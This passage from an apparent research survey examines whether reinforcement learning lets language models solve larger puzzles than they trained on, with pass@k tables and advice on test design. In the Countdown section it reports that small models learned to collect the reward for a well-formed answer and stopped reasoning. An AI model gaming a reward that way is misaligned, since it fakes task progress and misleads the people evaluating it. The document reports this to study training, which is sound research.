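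The same problem can occur in other puzzles. Countdown with two numbers takes a single operation, so the model never has to reuse a result. With three numbers, it has to combine a result with another number. With four, it may also have to combine two results, as in (8 − 2) × (3 + 1). Larger puzzles use these three kinds of step in longer expressions. Park and colleagues trained on puzzles with three and four numbers, which include all three kinds, whereas a range that stopped at three would leave out combining two results.

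Yang and colleagues trained on one depth after another, while the successful language models in the equation experiment trained on all sizes at once. Wang and colleagues used ScaleLogic, their puzzle of if-then rules, to compare both approaches with training on the hardest size alone.

### Sizes the model met before reinforcement learning

How hard a training size is for a model depends on what the model has already learned. For most published models, outsiders can't list the puzzles in the pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoids this by training a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, and a program turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A problem's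 size is its number of arithmetic operations. The 10 billion tokens of pretraining data contained problems with 2 to 10 operations, and half of the data was problems with 8 to 10.

The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14 or 17 to 20. The reward improved during training on 9 to 12 and on 11 to 14. It levelled off on 7 to 10, where the model had little left to learn, and on 17 to 20, where the model hardly ever succeeded.

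Test size also affected whether reinforcement learning extended what the model could do at all. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

- At 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the model trained on. The base model could already solve these problems within 128 attempts.
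- At 11 to 14 operations, the base model solved some problems within 128 attempts. Training on this range raised pass@128.
- At 15 to 20 operations, the base model almost always failed. Training on 11 to 14 raised pass@128 here too, although neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning had included such long problems.

The last result is the real test of larger sizes, with size ratios from about 1.07 to 1.43. It shows that reinforcement learning on moderately longer problems can carry over to still longer ones. It also suggests a rough rule for choosing the range, which is to train on instances that the base model usually fails but sometimes solves in many attempts. To apply this rule, the researcher first needs to measure the base model's pass@k. As the model improves, it can solve larger instances, so the researcher can repeat the measurement and move the range up.

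The benefit of a given range also depended on pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept reinforcement learning at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of the hardest problems in the pretraining data. Increasing that share improved the model both before and after reinforcement learning. But the gain from reinforcement learning was largest when the share was about 20%. At that level, reinforcement learning added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gain was smaller when pretraining included almost none of the hardest problems or many more of them. A range that works well for one base model may therefore be too hard or too easy for another.

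Midtraining can prepare a model for problem sizes that would otherwise be too hard. The researchers divided a fixed amount of computation between midtraining, mostly on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, and reinforcement learning on the same mixture of sizes. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest when most of the computation went to midtraining. On larger problems, with 15 to 20 operations, it was highest when midtraining was short and 80% of the computation went to reinforcement learning.

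The size ratio depends on which stages of training are counted. Zhang and colleagues count a problem as longer than the training data only if it exceeds the largest size in every stage. If a model practised on 5 to 10 vertices in reinforcement learning, a test at 20 has a size ratio of 2 by the usual definition, even if the model had already seen worked solutions with 30 vertices in an earlier stage.

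### From 11 people to 12

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch and controlled the sizes of the logic puzzles used in both midtraining and reinforcement learning. In each puzzle, the model has to work out which floor of a tower each person lives on. It receives the list of occupied floors, each person's best friend and a set of clues, such as that Zoe lives three floors above Ella. A program checks that each puzzle has exactly one solution and that it can be found by elimination, without trying out alternatives. Only a complete assignment counts as correct.

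| Stage | People per puzzle | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | none of these puzzles | 20 billion tokens of general text |
| Midtraining | 6 to 9 | worked solutions to 200,000 puzzles |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 to 11 | 31,666 puzzles |
| Test | 12 | 1,024 puzzles |

Midtraining also left out some combinations of clues. Its worked solutions include clues about a person's best friend and about the person on the highest floor, but none about the best friend of the person on the highest floor. Such combinations first appear in reinforcement learning, and all the 12-person puzzles contain them.

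Song and colleagues compared two ways of using the worked solutions. The staged models trained on them between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The mixed models trained on them during the last part of pretraining, and most continued to do so alongside reinforcement learning. The next table compares the staged model that later did best on the main tests with the mixed model that had the most worked solutions. It gives their pass@1 and pass@16 before reinforcement learning, estimated from 64 answers to each puzzle.

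| Puzzles | Staged: pass@1 | Staged: pass@16 | Mixed: pass@1 | Mixed: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 people, familiar clues | 86.97% | 99.99% | 51.98% | 98.83% |
| 8–9 people, new combinations | 1.86% | 12.77% | 1.31% | 13.09% |
| 10–11 people, new combinations | 0.03% | 0.37% | 0.17% | 2.34% |
| 12 people, new combinations | 0% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.75% |

The first two rows have the same number of people, so the steep drop between them comes from the new combinations of clues. The effect of size is clearer in the lower three rows. The mixed model's pass@1 fell from 1.31% with 8 or 9 people to 0.05% with 12, or about 33 correct answers out of 65,536. Guessing cannot explain even these few, because a random assignment of 12 people to 12 floors is correct about once in 479 million attempts.

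The figures also show why the smaller puzzles were necessary. During reinforcement learning, the model gave 16 answers to each puzzle, so pass@16 is the share of puzzles it could learn from at the start. Each update used 32 puzzles. If these were drawn evenly from the whole collection, about ten had 10 or 11 people, and the mixed model would at first have solved roughly one of these every four updates. Another ten had 8 or 9 people and familiar clues, and it would have solved nearly all of them at least once. Early learning came almost entirely from the smaller puzzles, as expected from the theorem about chains.

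After 12,000 updates, the best mixed models outperformed the staged ones on both the puzzle sizes used in training and the 12-person puzzles. This is evidence about when to use worked solutions, but it does not establish that any of the models had learned a general algorithm.

The model's training history is known, which makes its results easier to interpret. After pretraining alone, the model failed every puzzle in the table, so the general text had not taught it to solve them. The worked solutions stopped at 9 people and reinforcement learning stopped at 11, so a success at 12 cannot come from practice on puzzles of that size. Such practice is hard to rule out for a model downloaded from a company.

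However, the step from 11 people to 12 is small. The size ratio is 12/11, or about 1.09, although 12 is a third more than the largest number of people in any worked solution. A size-bound heuristic that works up to 11 people could easily work for one more. Ordinary errors would also have little more effect at 12. If a model placed each person correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, its accuracy would fall from 71.5% with 11 people to 69.4% with 12. A sharp drop in accuracy at 12 would be informative, but a good score there would rule out only methods that stop working almost exactly where training ended.

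### Setting the range and the test sizes

A training range should start at sizes the base model can sometimes solve and include every kind of step that larger instances require. It should also extend far enough that the obvious shortcuts start to fail. Leaving out the largest sizes keeps them available for testing and can reduce performance on them only slightly. In the experiment with Qwen, stopping at size 10 instead of 15 lowered performance at size 15 by 4.6 points, while dropping sizes 1 to 14 lowered it by 43.

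If there is a gap between the training sizes and the main test sizes, success also rules out methods that work only slightly beyond the training range. The right gap depends on the puzzle, and can be wide for chains of rules but only narrow for Countdown. If it is too wide, a model with a sound method may still fail because it makes a slip or runs out of tokens.

Testing at several sizes shows how accuracy falls as puzzles grow. Suppose a model trained on chains of up to 10 rules scores 30% at length 40. Its accuracy may have declined steadily from length 10, or stayed nearly perfect up to length 35 and then collapsed. Tests at lengths 15, 20, 30 and 40 would distinguish these cases, and the test at 15 would also show whether the model fails as soon as it leaves the training range.

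Researchers should set aside at least one test size and not use it to choose between training runs. Song and colleagues selected their staged model for comparison by its accuracy on puzzles with 10 and 11 people, without using the 12-person test. If a researcher tries dozens of settings and keeps the one that does best at the largest size, the score at that size will be too high, even though the model never trained on it.

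## Measuring the model at the larger sizes before training

Before training, the researcher should sample the base model many times on each test puzzle. If it already solves large puzzles once in a thousand attempts, training may only make those rare successes common instead of extending a method the model practised on small puzzles.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose the base model solves each test instance with probability 0.001 per sample. Its pass@1 is 0.1% and its pass@1000 is about 63%. A researcher who samples one answer to each of 50 instances will measure a score of 0% about 95% of the time. Even 64 answers to one instance will include a correct one only 6% of the time.

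Testing more instances does not replace sampling each one more often. A model that averages 0.1% might solve every instance 0.1% of the time, which would give a pass@1000 of about 63%. It might also have a 5% success rate on one instance in fifty and never solve the others, in which case its pass@1000 would be about 2%.

If every sample fails, the result still limits how high the success rate can be. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give the standard bound. After n failures and no successes, the success rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

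1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If every sample fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate is 4.6% for 64 samples, 0.3% for 1,000 and 0.037% for 8,192. The bound never reaches zero, so no finite number of samples proves that a model lacks a skill.

Small samples can make a gain look like a new ability. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on some of Reasoning Gym's games and tested it on one they had left out. Accuracy rose from 0% to 3.3%, which they took as a sign that training can create entirely new reasoning capabilities. But they tested 50 problems in three runs, and no successes in 150 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of up to 2%, so the model may have had some ability at the game before training.

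The bound also holds only for the sampling settings the researcher used. Wu and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95, so the model picked each token from the smallest set of candidates that together have 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside this set will never appear, however many samples the researcher draws, but could appear under looser settings.

Answer format can also distort the comparison. Wu and colleagues found that their base model often wrote answers in a form the verifier rejected, while the trained model, having practised on Reasoning Gym puzzles, generally used the right one. They clarified the instructions and made the verifier accept more forms. Without these changes, some of the apparent gain from training would have come from formatting.

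### Graph colouring before and after ProRL

The trained model in that comparison was ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues made it by training a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for an unusually long time with a modified form of GRPO. Wu and colleagues ran the base model and ProRL on graph colouring at several sizes. ProRL coloured every graph with 10 or 15 vertices on its first attempt. The table gives the base model's pass@k at these sizes and compares the two models at 20 vertices.

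| Attempts (k) | Base, 10 vertices | Base, 15 vertices | Base, 20 vertices | ProRL, 20 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 42.1% | 22.2% | 0.1% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 74.2% | 38.2% | 2.3% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 84.1% | 18.7% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 36.6% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 40.6% | 100% |
| 2,048 | – | – | 76.2% | 100% |
| 4,096 | – | – | 90.1% | 100% |

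The base model solves nine in ten of the 20-vertex graphs when it gets 4,096 attempts at each. Testing with only a few attempts per graph makes the 20-vertex result look like a new ability. The exact values are noisy, because the measured pass@k rises from 0.1% to 2.3% between 4 and 8 attempts, while doubling the number of attempts can at most double the true value. The overall rise is still too large to be noise.

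Wu and colleagues classify the result at 15 vertices as *preservation*, because both models reach 100%. They classify the result at 20 vertices as *expansion*, because ProRL is still ahead at the largest number of attempts. They regard such expansion as real but uncommon. Across their benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic. They hold that base models catch up only in fields where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere.

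Whether the 20-vertex result counts as expansion depends on how many attempts were sampled from the base model. At 256 attempts, the base model had solved 94.1% of the 15-vertex graphs, so a researcher who stopped there would have called that result expansion as well. For most of the 20-vertex graphs, the table supports the view that training made a rare success common. For the remaining tenth, training could have done the same or enabled the model to solve graphs it couldn't solve before, since 4,096 failures still allow a success rate of up to 0.07%.

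Making a rare success common can still be a large change. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model may handle parts of a colouring but seldom get them all right. A model that colours each vertex correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, would solve a 20-vertex graph about once in 1,250 attempts. At 99.4% per vertex, it would solve 89% of these graphs on the first attempt, close to ProRL's score. The whole gain could therefore come from colouring each vertex more reliably, without learning a new method.

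The base model's successes could also be luck. A connected graph with 20 vertices and no cycles has 19 edges, and a random colouring with three colours is valid with probability (2/3)^19, or about 0.045%. Random guessing would therefore give a pass@k of about 37% at 1,024 attempts and 84% at 4,096, not far below the base model's results. With twice as many edges, guessing would almost never work. To find out whether guessing could explain the results, the researcher needs the number of edges in each graph, or a program that makes as many random guesses as the model makes attempts.

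Density also affects how much ProRL's success means. If a graph is sparse enough, a simple greedy rule can colour it. For three colours, the solver repeatedly removes a vertex that has at most two neighbours left. If this empties the graph, the solver puts the vertices back in reverse order and gives each one a colour that its neighbours don't have. There is always a free colour, so the solver never has to search or undo a choice. Success on such graphs would be evidence that the model can execute steps carefully at larger sizes, but not that it has a search method that works at those sizes. Running the greedy rule on the test graphs would show how many it fails to colour.

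The size ratio is uncertain too. Wu and colleagues say only that ProRL was trained on Reasoning Gym data. If it was trained on the easy setting, with 10 vertices, the ratio is 2. If it was trained on the hard setting, which includes graphs of up to 20 vertices, the test would not go beyond the training range.

### When the starting model rarely succeeds

The base model's success rate also helps to predict whether reinforcement learning will work. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models a network of ten variables, each either 0 or 1, with a table showing how each one depends on others. The model had to calculate the probabilities for one variable, to within 0.01. There were three types of question:

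- *Association*: another variable has been observed to be 1.
- *Intervention*: someone sets another variable to 1, which cuts its link to its own causes.
- *Counterfactual*: one variable was observed to be 0, and the question is what would have happened if another had been set to 1.

The size of a question is the number of variables that matter for its answer. The whole network always has ten variables, so the amount of text the model reads stays roughly the same. Larger questions require more *marginalisation*, which means adding up probabilities over the possible values of unknown variables.

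Lu and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. Training included questions of every size, so the experiment does not test sizes beyond the training range. The table gives accuracy on intervention questions after training on questions of the same type.

| Model and training | 1–2 variables | 3–4 variables | 5–10 variables |
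|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 billion, supervised | 97.7% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 91.6% | 58.6% |
| 7 billion, supervised | 99.1% | 13.1% | 16.4% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 100% | 99.4% | 85.6% |
| 32 billion, supervised | 99.7% | 45.9% | 22.1% |

Reinforcement learning helped the two larger models most on questions with three or more relevant variables. The smallest model did worse than its supervised counterpart at every puzzle size. Before reinforcement learning, the smallest model tried to calculate step by step but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, it often gave an answer with no calculation. The larger models kept calculating and more often dealt with one or two variables at a time, instead of writing out one enormous sum.

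On counterfactual questions, reinforcement learning did no better than supervised training for any model. Lu and colleagues saw no attempt at the standard method in the solutions they read, either before or after training. Explaining the method in the prompt made little difference. They conclude that reinforcement learning is ineffective when the starting model reasons too poorly about a task.

The counterfactual results also show how easily a shortcut can inflate a score. After reinforcement learning, the largest model scored 73.3% on all 8,000 test questions. When Lu and colleagues kept only the 712 questions where the observation and the intervention made a measurable difference to the answer, its score fell to 16.4%. On most of the other questions, a model could ignore part of the question and still answer correctly.

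### Supervised fine-tuning as a control

A supervised model trained on the same instances helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of practice with the puzzle. If the supervised model does equally well at the larger sizes, reinforcement learning was not necessary for the result.

The control is more useful the more closely the two kinds of training match. In the main comparison by Lu and colleagues, the supervised models gave their answers directly, while the models under reinforcement learning could write out their reasoning. The gaps in the table therefore reflect both the training method and the use of written reasoning. Written reasoning accounts for much of the difference. On association and intervention questions, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model did better when asked to reason step by step than the supervised model of the same size did after training.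 A closer control would train the supervised model on worked solutions to puzzles of the same sizes and give both models the same token budget.

Comparing the two kinds of training only at pass@1 can also mislead. Wu and colleagues trained the same mathematics language model on the same dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics problems, the DAPO model led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the supervised model led by 66.9% to 55.1%. Both trained models therefore need to be sampled as many times as the base model at the test sizes.

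### Component skills and complete solutions

Lu and colleagues compared models that differed in both size and starting ability. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) keeps the model the same and changes what it practises before reinforcement learning. The puzzles apply two operations to strings of five digits. One rotates the string by moving its first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, rotating 58213 gives 82135, and adding 3 to the first digit then gives 12135. Each test problem has two to four steps and uses each operation at least once.

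Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete correct solution and how well it performs each component skill separately. If a model has the skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning might still teach it to combine them. Qu sampled 64 answers to each of 150 test problems, then ran the same GRPO training on every model. The last column is the average of three runs.

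| Model and earlier practice | Rotation / addition alone | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, each operation separately | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, each operation separately | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, each separately, then 100 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, each separately, then 300 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% |
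| Qwen3-1.7B, rotation only, then 300 combined examples | 97% / 0% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% |

Component skills alone did not predict whether a model would improve with reinforcement learning. Qwen3 performed both operations perfectly but learned nothing from reinforcement learning until it had seen some examples that combined them. In the last row, the model failed every separate test of addition, yet it sometimes added correctly within a longer solution and improved with training. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that measuring component skills improves on predictions made by counting complete solutions.

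Gemma appears to be an exception, because it went from no successes in 9,600 samples to a pass@1 of 47.6%. Qu later found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were evidently enough for learning to start. If Qu had sampled only the test problems, Gemma would have seemed to learn without any initial successes.

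The training and test problems in this experiment have the same range of lengths. In a test on larger puzzles, the training rewards can come from small puzzles alone, so the researcher needs the base model's success rate at both the training and test sizes.

For problems that the model never solves, Qu also proposes supplying the first steps of a correct solution and measuring how often the model completes the rest. On a chain of 40 rules, a model might finish reliably from step 30 but never from the start. It would then be able to do the individual steps but not the whole chain. If it still fails with only one step left, it probably lacks a component skill.

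### Interpreting scores before and after training

| Base model at the test size | Trained model at the test size | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| Solves most instances on the first attempt | Does the same | The ability was there before training |
| Seldom succeeds on the first attempt but solves most instances within k attempts | Solves most on the first attempt | Training made successes more reliable; the base model's solutions have to be read to rule out luck |
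| Never succeeds in n samples per instance | Solves most on the first attempt | Training probably extended what the model can do, although its earlier success rate on any one instance could have been as high as about 3/n |
| Never succeeds | Never succeeds | Training produced no detectable ability at this size, for reasons still unknown |
| Solves more instances at large k | Solves fewer at large k | Training made some solutions harder to reach, even if pass@1 rose |

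The last combination occurred in a Reasoning Gym puzzle about counting animals' legs. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

Averages can also hide changes in which instances a model solves. On one set of language puzzles in the same study, another model solved 12 problems both before and after training, but only 10 of them were the same. The researcher should therefore test the model on the same instances before and after training and record the result for each instance.

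## Results on larger puzzles

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. They made a single pass through about 419,000 puzzles, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They tested the models on puzzles with five and six numbers, which are 1.25 and 1.5 times the size of the largest training puzzles.

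### Countdown with five and six numbers

The researchers sampled 32 answers to each test puzzle. The table shows average accuracy, pass@32 and the share of puzzles with all 32 answers correct.

| Numbers | Model | Average accuracy | pass@32 | All 32 correct | Base model's pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 billion | 82% | 93% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 billion | 81% | 94% | 56% | 20% |
| 4 | 7 billion | 86% | 98% | 61% | 36% |
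| 5 | 1.5 billion | 36% | 68% | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 3 billion | 39% | 68% | 12% | 3% |
| 5 | 7 billion | 46% | 75% | 15% | 8% |
| 6 | 1.5 billion | 10% | 41% | 0% | 1% |
| 6 | 3 billion | 18% | 45% | 2% | 0% |
| 6 | 7 billion | 17% | 45% | 2% | 2% |

Training clearly helped at both larger sizes, but pass@32 overstates how dependable the models are. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 45% of the six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, yet only 17% of its answers were correct. It never solved the other 55%, whereas a 17% chance of success on every puzzle would have given a pass@32 of 99.7%. As the puzzles grew, the model solved fewer of them, and its accuracy on those it solved at least once fell from 88% with four numbers to 61% with five and 38% with six.

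The 7-billion-parameter model's training reward eventually started to fall, so its figures come from the last checkpoint before the decline. This choice did not depend on the test puzzles. By the end of training, the model's average accuracy had fallen to 35% on puzzles with five numbers and 14% on those with six. The six-number results come from only one training run per model.

The trained models did not have enough tokens to reach these scores by listing every expression. Between four and six numbers, the token budget grew fourfold while the number of written expressions grew 4,032-fold. At roughly 20 tokens per expression, 4,096 tokens cover about 200 of the 793,002 different calculations. Under the same limit, the base models tended to guess one expression after another until they ran out of tokens, and in 32 attempts they solved at most 2% of the six-number puzzles. The trained models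 must be choosing better candidates, for example by looking for factors of the target or by combining two numbers to leave a smaller puzzle. Many six-number puzzles also have several solutions, so finding one is easier than the number of calculations suggests.

The table includes only the training runs that worked. The two smaller models often learned to collect the 0.1 reward for a well-formed answer and stopped writing reasoning. To counter this, Park and colleagues began training with 16 answers per puzzle for the smallest model and 8 for the middle one, then went down to 4. They discarded unstable runs, which left two out of three for each of these models.

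### A generator that favours sums

The usual Countdown generator picks numbers, operations and an arrangement of brackets at random, and keeps the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. Park and colleagues point out that this favours addition in two ways. First, the generator can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways (24 orders of the numbers times 5 arrangements of brackets), but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Second, adding or subtracting random numbers gives a result in the permitted range about half the time, while multiplying or dividing them does so only about 5% of the time. Each multiplication or division therefore makes an expression about ten times rarer, so three would make it about a thousand times rarer.

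To count the kinds of expression in a dataset, the researchers reduce each expression to a *pattern*. They replace the numbers with letters, draw the expression as a tree with an operation at each branching point, and merge trees that perform the same calculation, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B). This gives 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. In 10,000 puzzles from an existing dataset, 18 of these 114 patterns never occurred. The generator in Reasoning Gym requires every intermediate result to be a whole number, so it can never produce 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, which many people find very hard.

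Such a generator could make a model seem to generalize to larger puzzles better than it does. If most large puzzles can be solved using only addition and subtraction, a model could score well on them without being able to handle division at any puzzle size.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the pattern first, then try random numbers in it until the result is in range. They collected up to 4,000 training puzzles per pattern. Fifteen patterns had fewer, including A × B × C × D with 188, because four random numbers rarely have a product below 100. The test set has ten puzzles for each pattern with three to five numbers and one for each of the 3,494 patterns with six. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the existing dataset instead, its accuracy rose smoothly, but it never learned most of the four-number patterns reliably.

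### New sizes and new combinations

A six-number puzzle is larger than any in training, and its solution may also combine operations in an unfamiliar way. Park and colleagues test these two difficulties separately. They test the second on puzzles of sizes within the training range, using a family of patterns that they removed from training. The family consists of A ÷ B + C, six four-number patterns that contain it, and eight that turn into it after one calculation, such as (A + B) ÷ C + D.

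The model's progress on these patterns was very uneven. The researchers drew 1,024 answers to each test puzzle, or 10,240 per pattern, and counted those that solved the puzzle with the intended pattern. For A ÷ B + C, the count rose from 127 before training to 5,631 afterwards. For A ÷ B + C ÷ D, it rose from 24 to 7,159, but for (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D, it rose only from 0 to 21. The model hardly learned some patterns in the family, which an average over the whole family would hide.

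Training on a wider variety of small puzzles also improved results on larger ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 36% on five-number puzzles after training on all the patterns, compared with 25% after training on a random half of them. Its pass@32 was 68% with all the patterns and 52% with half.

The model never got past the formatting shortcut in any of the three runs that trained only on three-number puzzles, whereas all three runs that trained only on four-number puzzles succeeded. The failed runs don't show how far a skill learned on three numbers would extend, because the model never learned such a skill.

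### Balanced and unbalanced trees

Among puzzles with equally many numbers, some patterns were much harder to learn than others. Park and colleagues sort patterns by the last operation in the calculation, which is the root of the tree, and by how many numbers are on each side of it. (A + B) × (C − D) is *balanced*, with two numbers on each side. Unbalanced patterns are *left-heavy* or *right-heavy*.

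For the numbers 1, 4, 5 and 7 with the target 9, a left-heavy solution is (5 × 7 + 1) ÷ 4. A model that writes it from left to right can calculate that 5 × 7 is 35 and that adding 1 gives 36 before it has to choose the division. Only the 4 remains at that point, so both numbers in the division are already determined, and 36 ÷ 4 is 9.

The right-heavy solution for making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The model has to write "8 ÷" before it writes 3 − 8 ÷ 3, but the division is a good choice only because that expression equals 1/3. Park and colleagues call this need to plan ahead the *lookahead bottleneck*.

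During training, the models became reliable on balanced patterns first, then on left-heavy ones, and last on right-heavy ones. The same order appeared on the five-number puzzles, which were not in training. The next table shows how often answers with a four-number pattern of each shape were correct at the end of training.

| Last operation and shape | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
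| Division, left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction, balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |

Models did better on balanced patterns in every column, but these trees are also shallower, with two levels of operations instead of three. Left-heavy and right-heavy trees have the same depth, so comparing them is a better test of the lookahead account. The smallest model did much worse on right-heavy division than on left-heavy division. The two larger models' scores differed by only one to three points, and the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy patterns with subtraction. The largest model's score on right-heavy division also had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. The evidence that right-heavy trees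 remain harder for larger models therefore comes mainly from the order in which models learned the patterns, which was the same in several runs and in a model from another series, Qwen3.

Park and colleagues also trained the 3-billion model to write operations before the numbers, as in div(add(1, 2), 3). In this notation the model has to commit to the last operation first, whatever the shape of the tree. Balanced patterns were still easier, but the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy ones mostly disappeared, as the lookahead account predicts.

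The researchers also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on correct answers, without reinforcement learning. It became fairly reliable on right-heavy four-number patterns first and on balanced ones last, so the difficulty of right-heavy patterns depends on how the model learns and not just on the arithmetic. This supervised model reached a pass@32 of 33% on five-number puzzles, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. But its training data included no written reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

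The lookahead account may not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning, because such a model could calculate 3 − 8 ÷ 3 first and put the full expression together afterwards. Right-heavy trees should be a problem only if the model also tries out complete expressions from left to right in its reasoning, and the scores for final answers do not show whether it does.

### Knights and knaves with eight people

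In an early experiment with a logic puzzle, performance dropped much less beyond the training range. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 knights and knaves puzzles with three to seven people. It then tested the model on puzzles with two to eight people.

| People | Before training | After training |
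|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% |
| 6 | 6% | 91% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% |
| 8 | 1% | 67% |

Random guessing would solve only 0.4% of the eight-person puzzles, so the model's 67% accuracy reflects real ability at that size. Accuracy fell by 13 points from seven people to eight, only slightly more than the 11-point drop from six to seven, both sizes the model had trained on. If mistakes about different people were independent, the model would be right about each person 98.4% of the time with six people, 96.9% with seven and 95.1% with eight. Whatever makes the larger puzzles harder also affected accuracy within the training range.

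The model probably didn't solve the eight-person puzzles by checking every possibility. Eight people have 256 possible assignments, so the training limit of 4,096 tokens would leave only 16 tokens for each. The model's answers averaged about 2,000 tokens after 1,000 training steps, up from 500 at the start. A model could avoid many of these checks by assuming that one person is a knight and following the consequences until it finds a contradiction.

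Still, a single extra person gives a size ratio of only 1.14, so the test would not expose a method that fails at ten.

### A cube with more turns

A cube scrambled with more turns is harder to solve, although the number of pieces stays the same. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made each puzzle by applying random turns to a solved 2 × 2 Rubik's cube. The model then had up to 25 moves to solve it and saw the new state after every move.

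SCOUT first trains a network of about 10,000 parameters to solve the puzzle by trial and error. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then trains on this network's solutions before starting its own reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of cubes that the models solved. Scores at the training depth come from the main experiment, which used the same base model.

| Turns in training | At the training depth | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
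|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 96% | – | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | – | – | 58% | 45% |

Near-perfect accuracy at the training depth was a poor predictor of accuracy at greater depths. The model trained on cubes scrambled with one turn solved all cubes at that depth but only a third of those scrambled with two. Accuracy on five-turn cubes rose from 12% to 45% as the training depth increased from one turn to three.

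Reinforcement learning probably contributed little to these results. At three turns, the model scored 89% after supervised training on the small network's solutions, and reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. With reinforcement learning alone, it reached only 14%. The untrained model scored 4% at three turns, but the experiment has no scores for it at four and five turns to compare with the 58% and 45%.

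The number of turns can also exaggerate the difficulty, because a random turn may undo the one before it. If the generator picks each turn independently from six possibilities, about 42% of four-turn scrambles and 52% of five-turn scrambles contain a turn followed directly by its reverse. Those cubes are at most two and three moves from solved, respectively. A model that solved 90% of cubes within three moves of solved, and no others, would still score about 47% on five-turn cubes, close to the measured 45%. It would score about 40% on four-turn cubes, well below the measured 58%, so the four-turn result is stronger evidence of some ability beyond the training depth. A 2 × 2 cube has only about 3.7 million positions, so a program could settle the question by computing each test cube's true distance from solved.

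### Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour

Larger grids usually have more objects as well as more space. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked cells but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Minesweeper, the player uncovers safe cells using numbers that show how many neighbouring cells contain mines. In Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles out of the way so that one car can reach the exit.

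In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one setting of each game and tested it on a harder setting.

| Game | Training | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6 × 6 grid, 2 boxes | 7 × 7 grid, 3 boxes |
| Minesweeper | 6 × 6 grid, 7 mines | 7 × 7 grid, 10 mines |
| Rush Hour | 6 × 6 grid, 7 vehicles | 6 × 6 grid, 9 vehicles |

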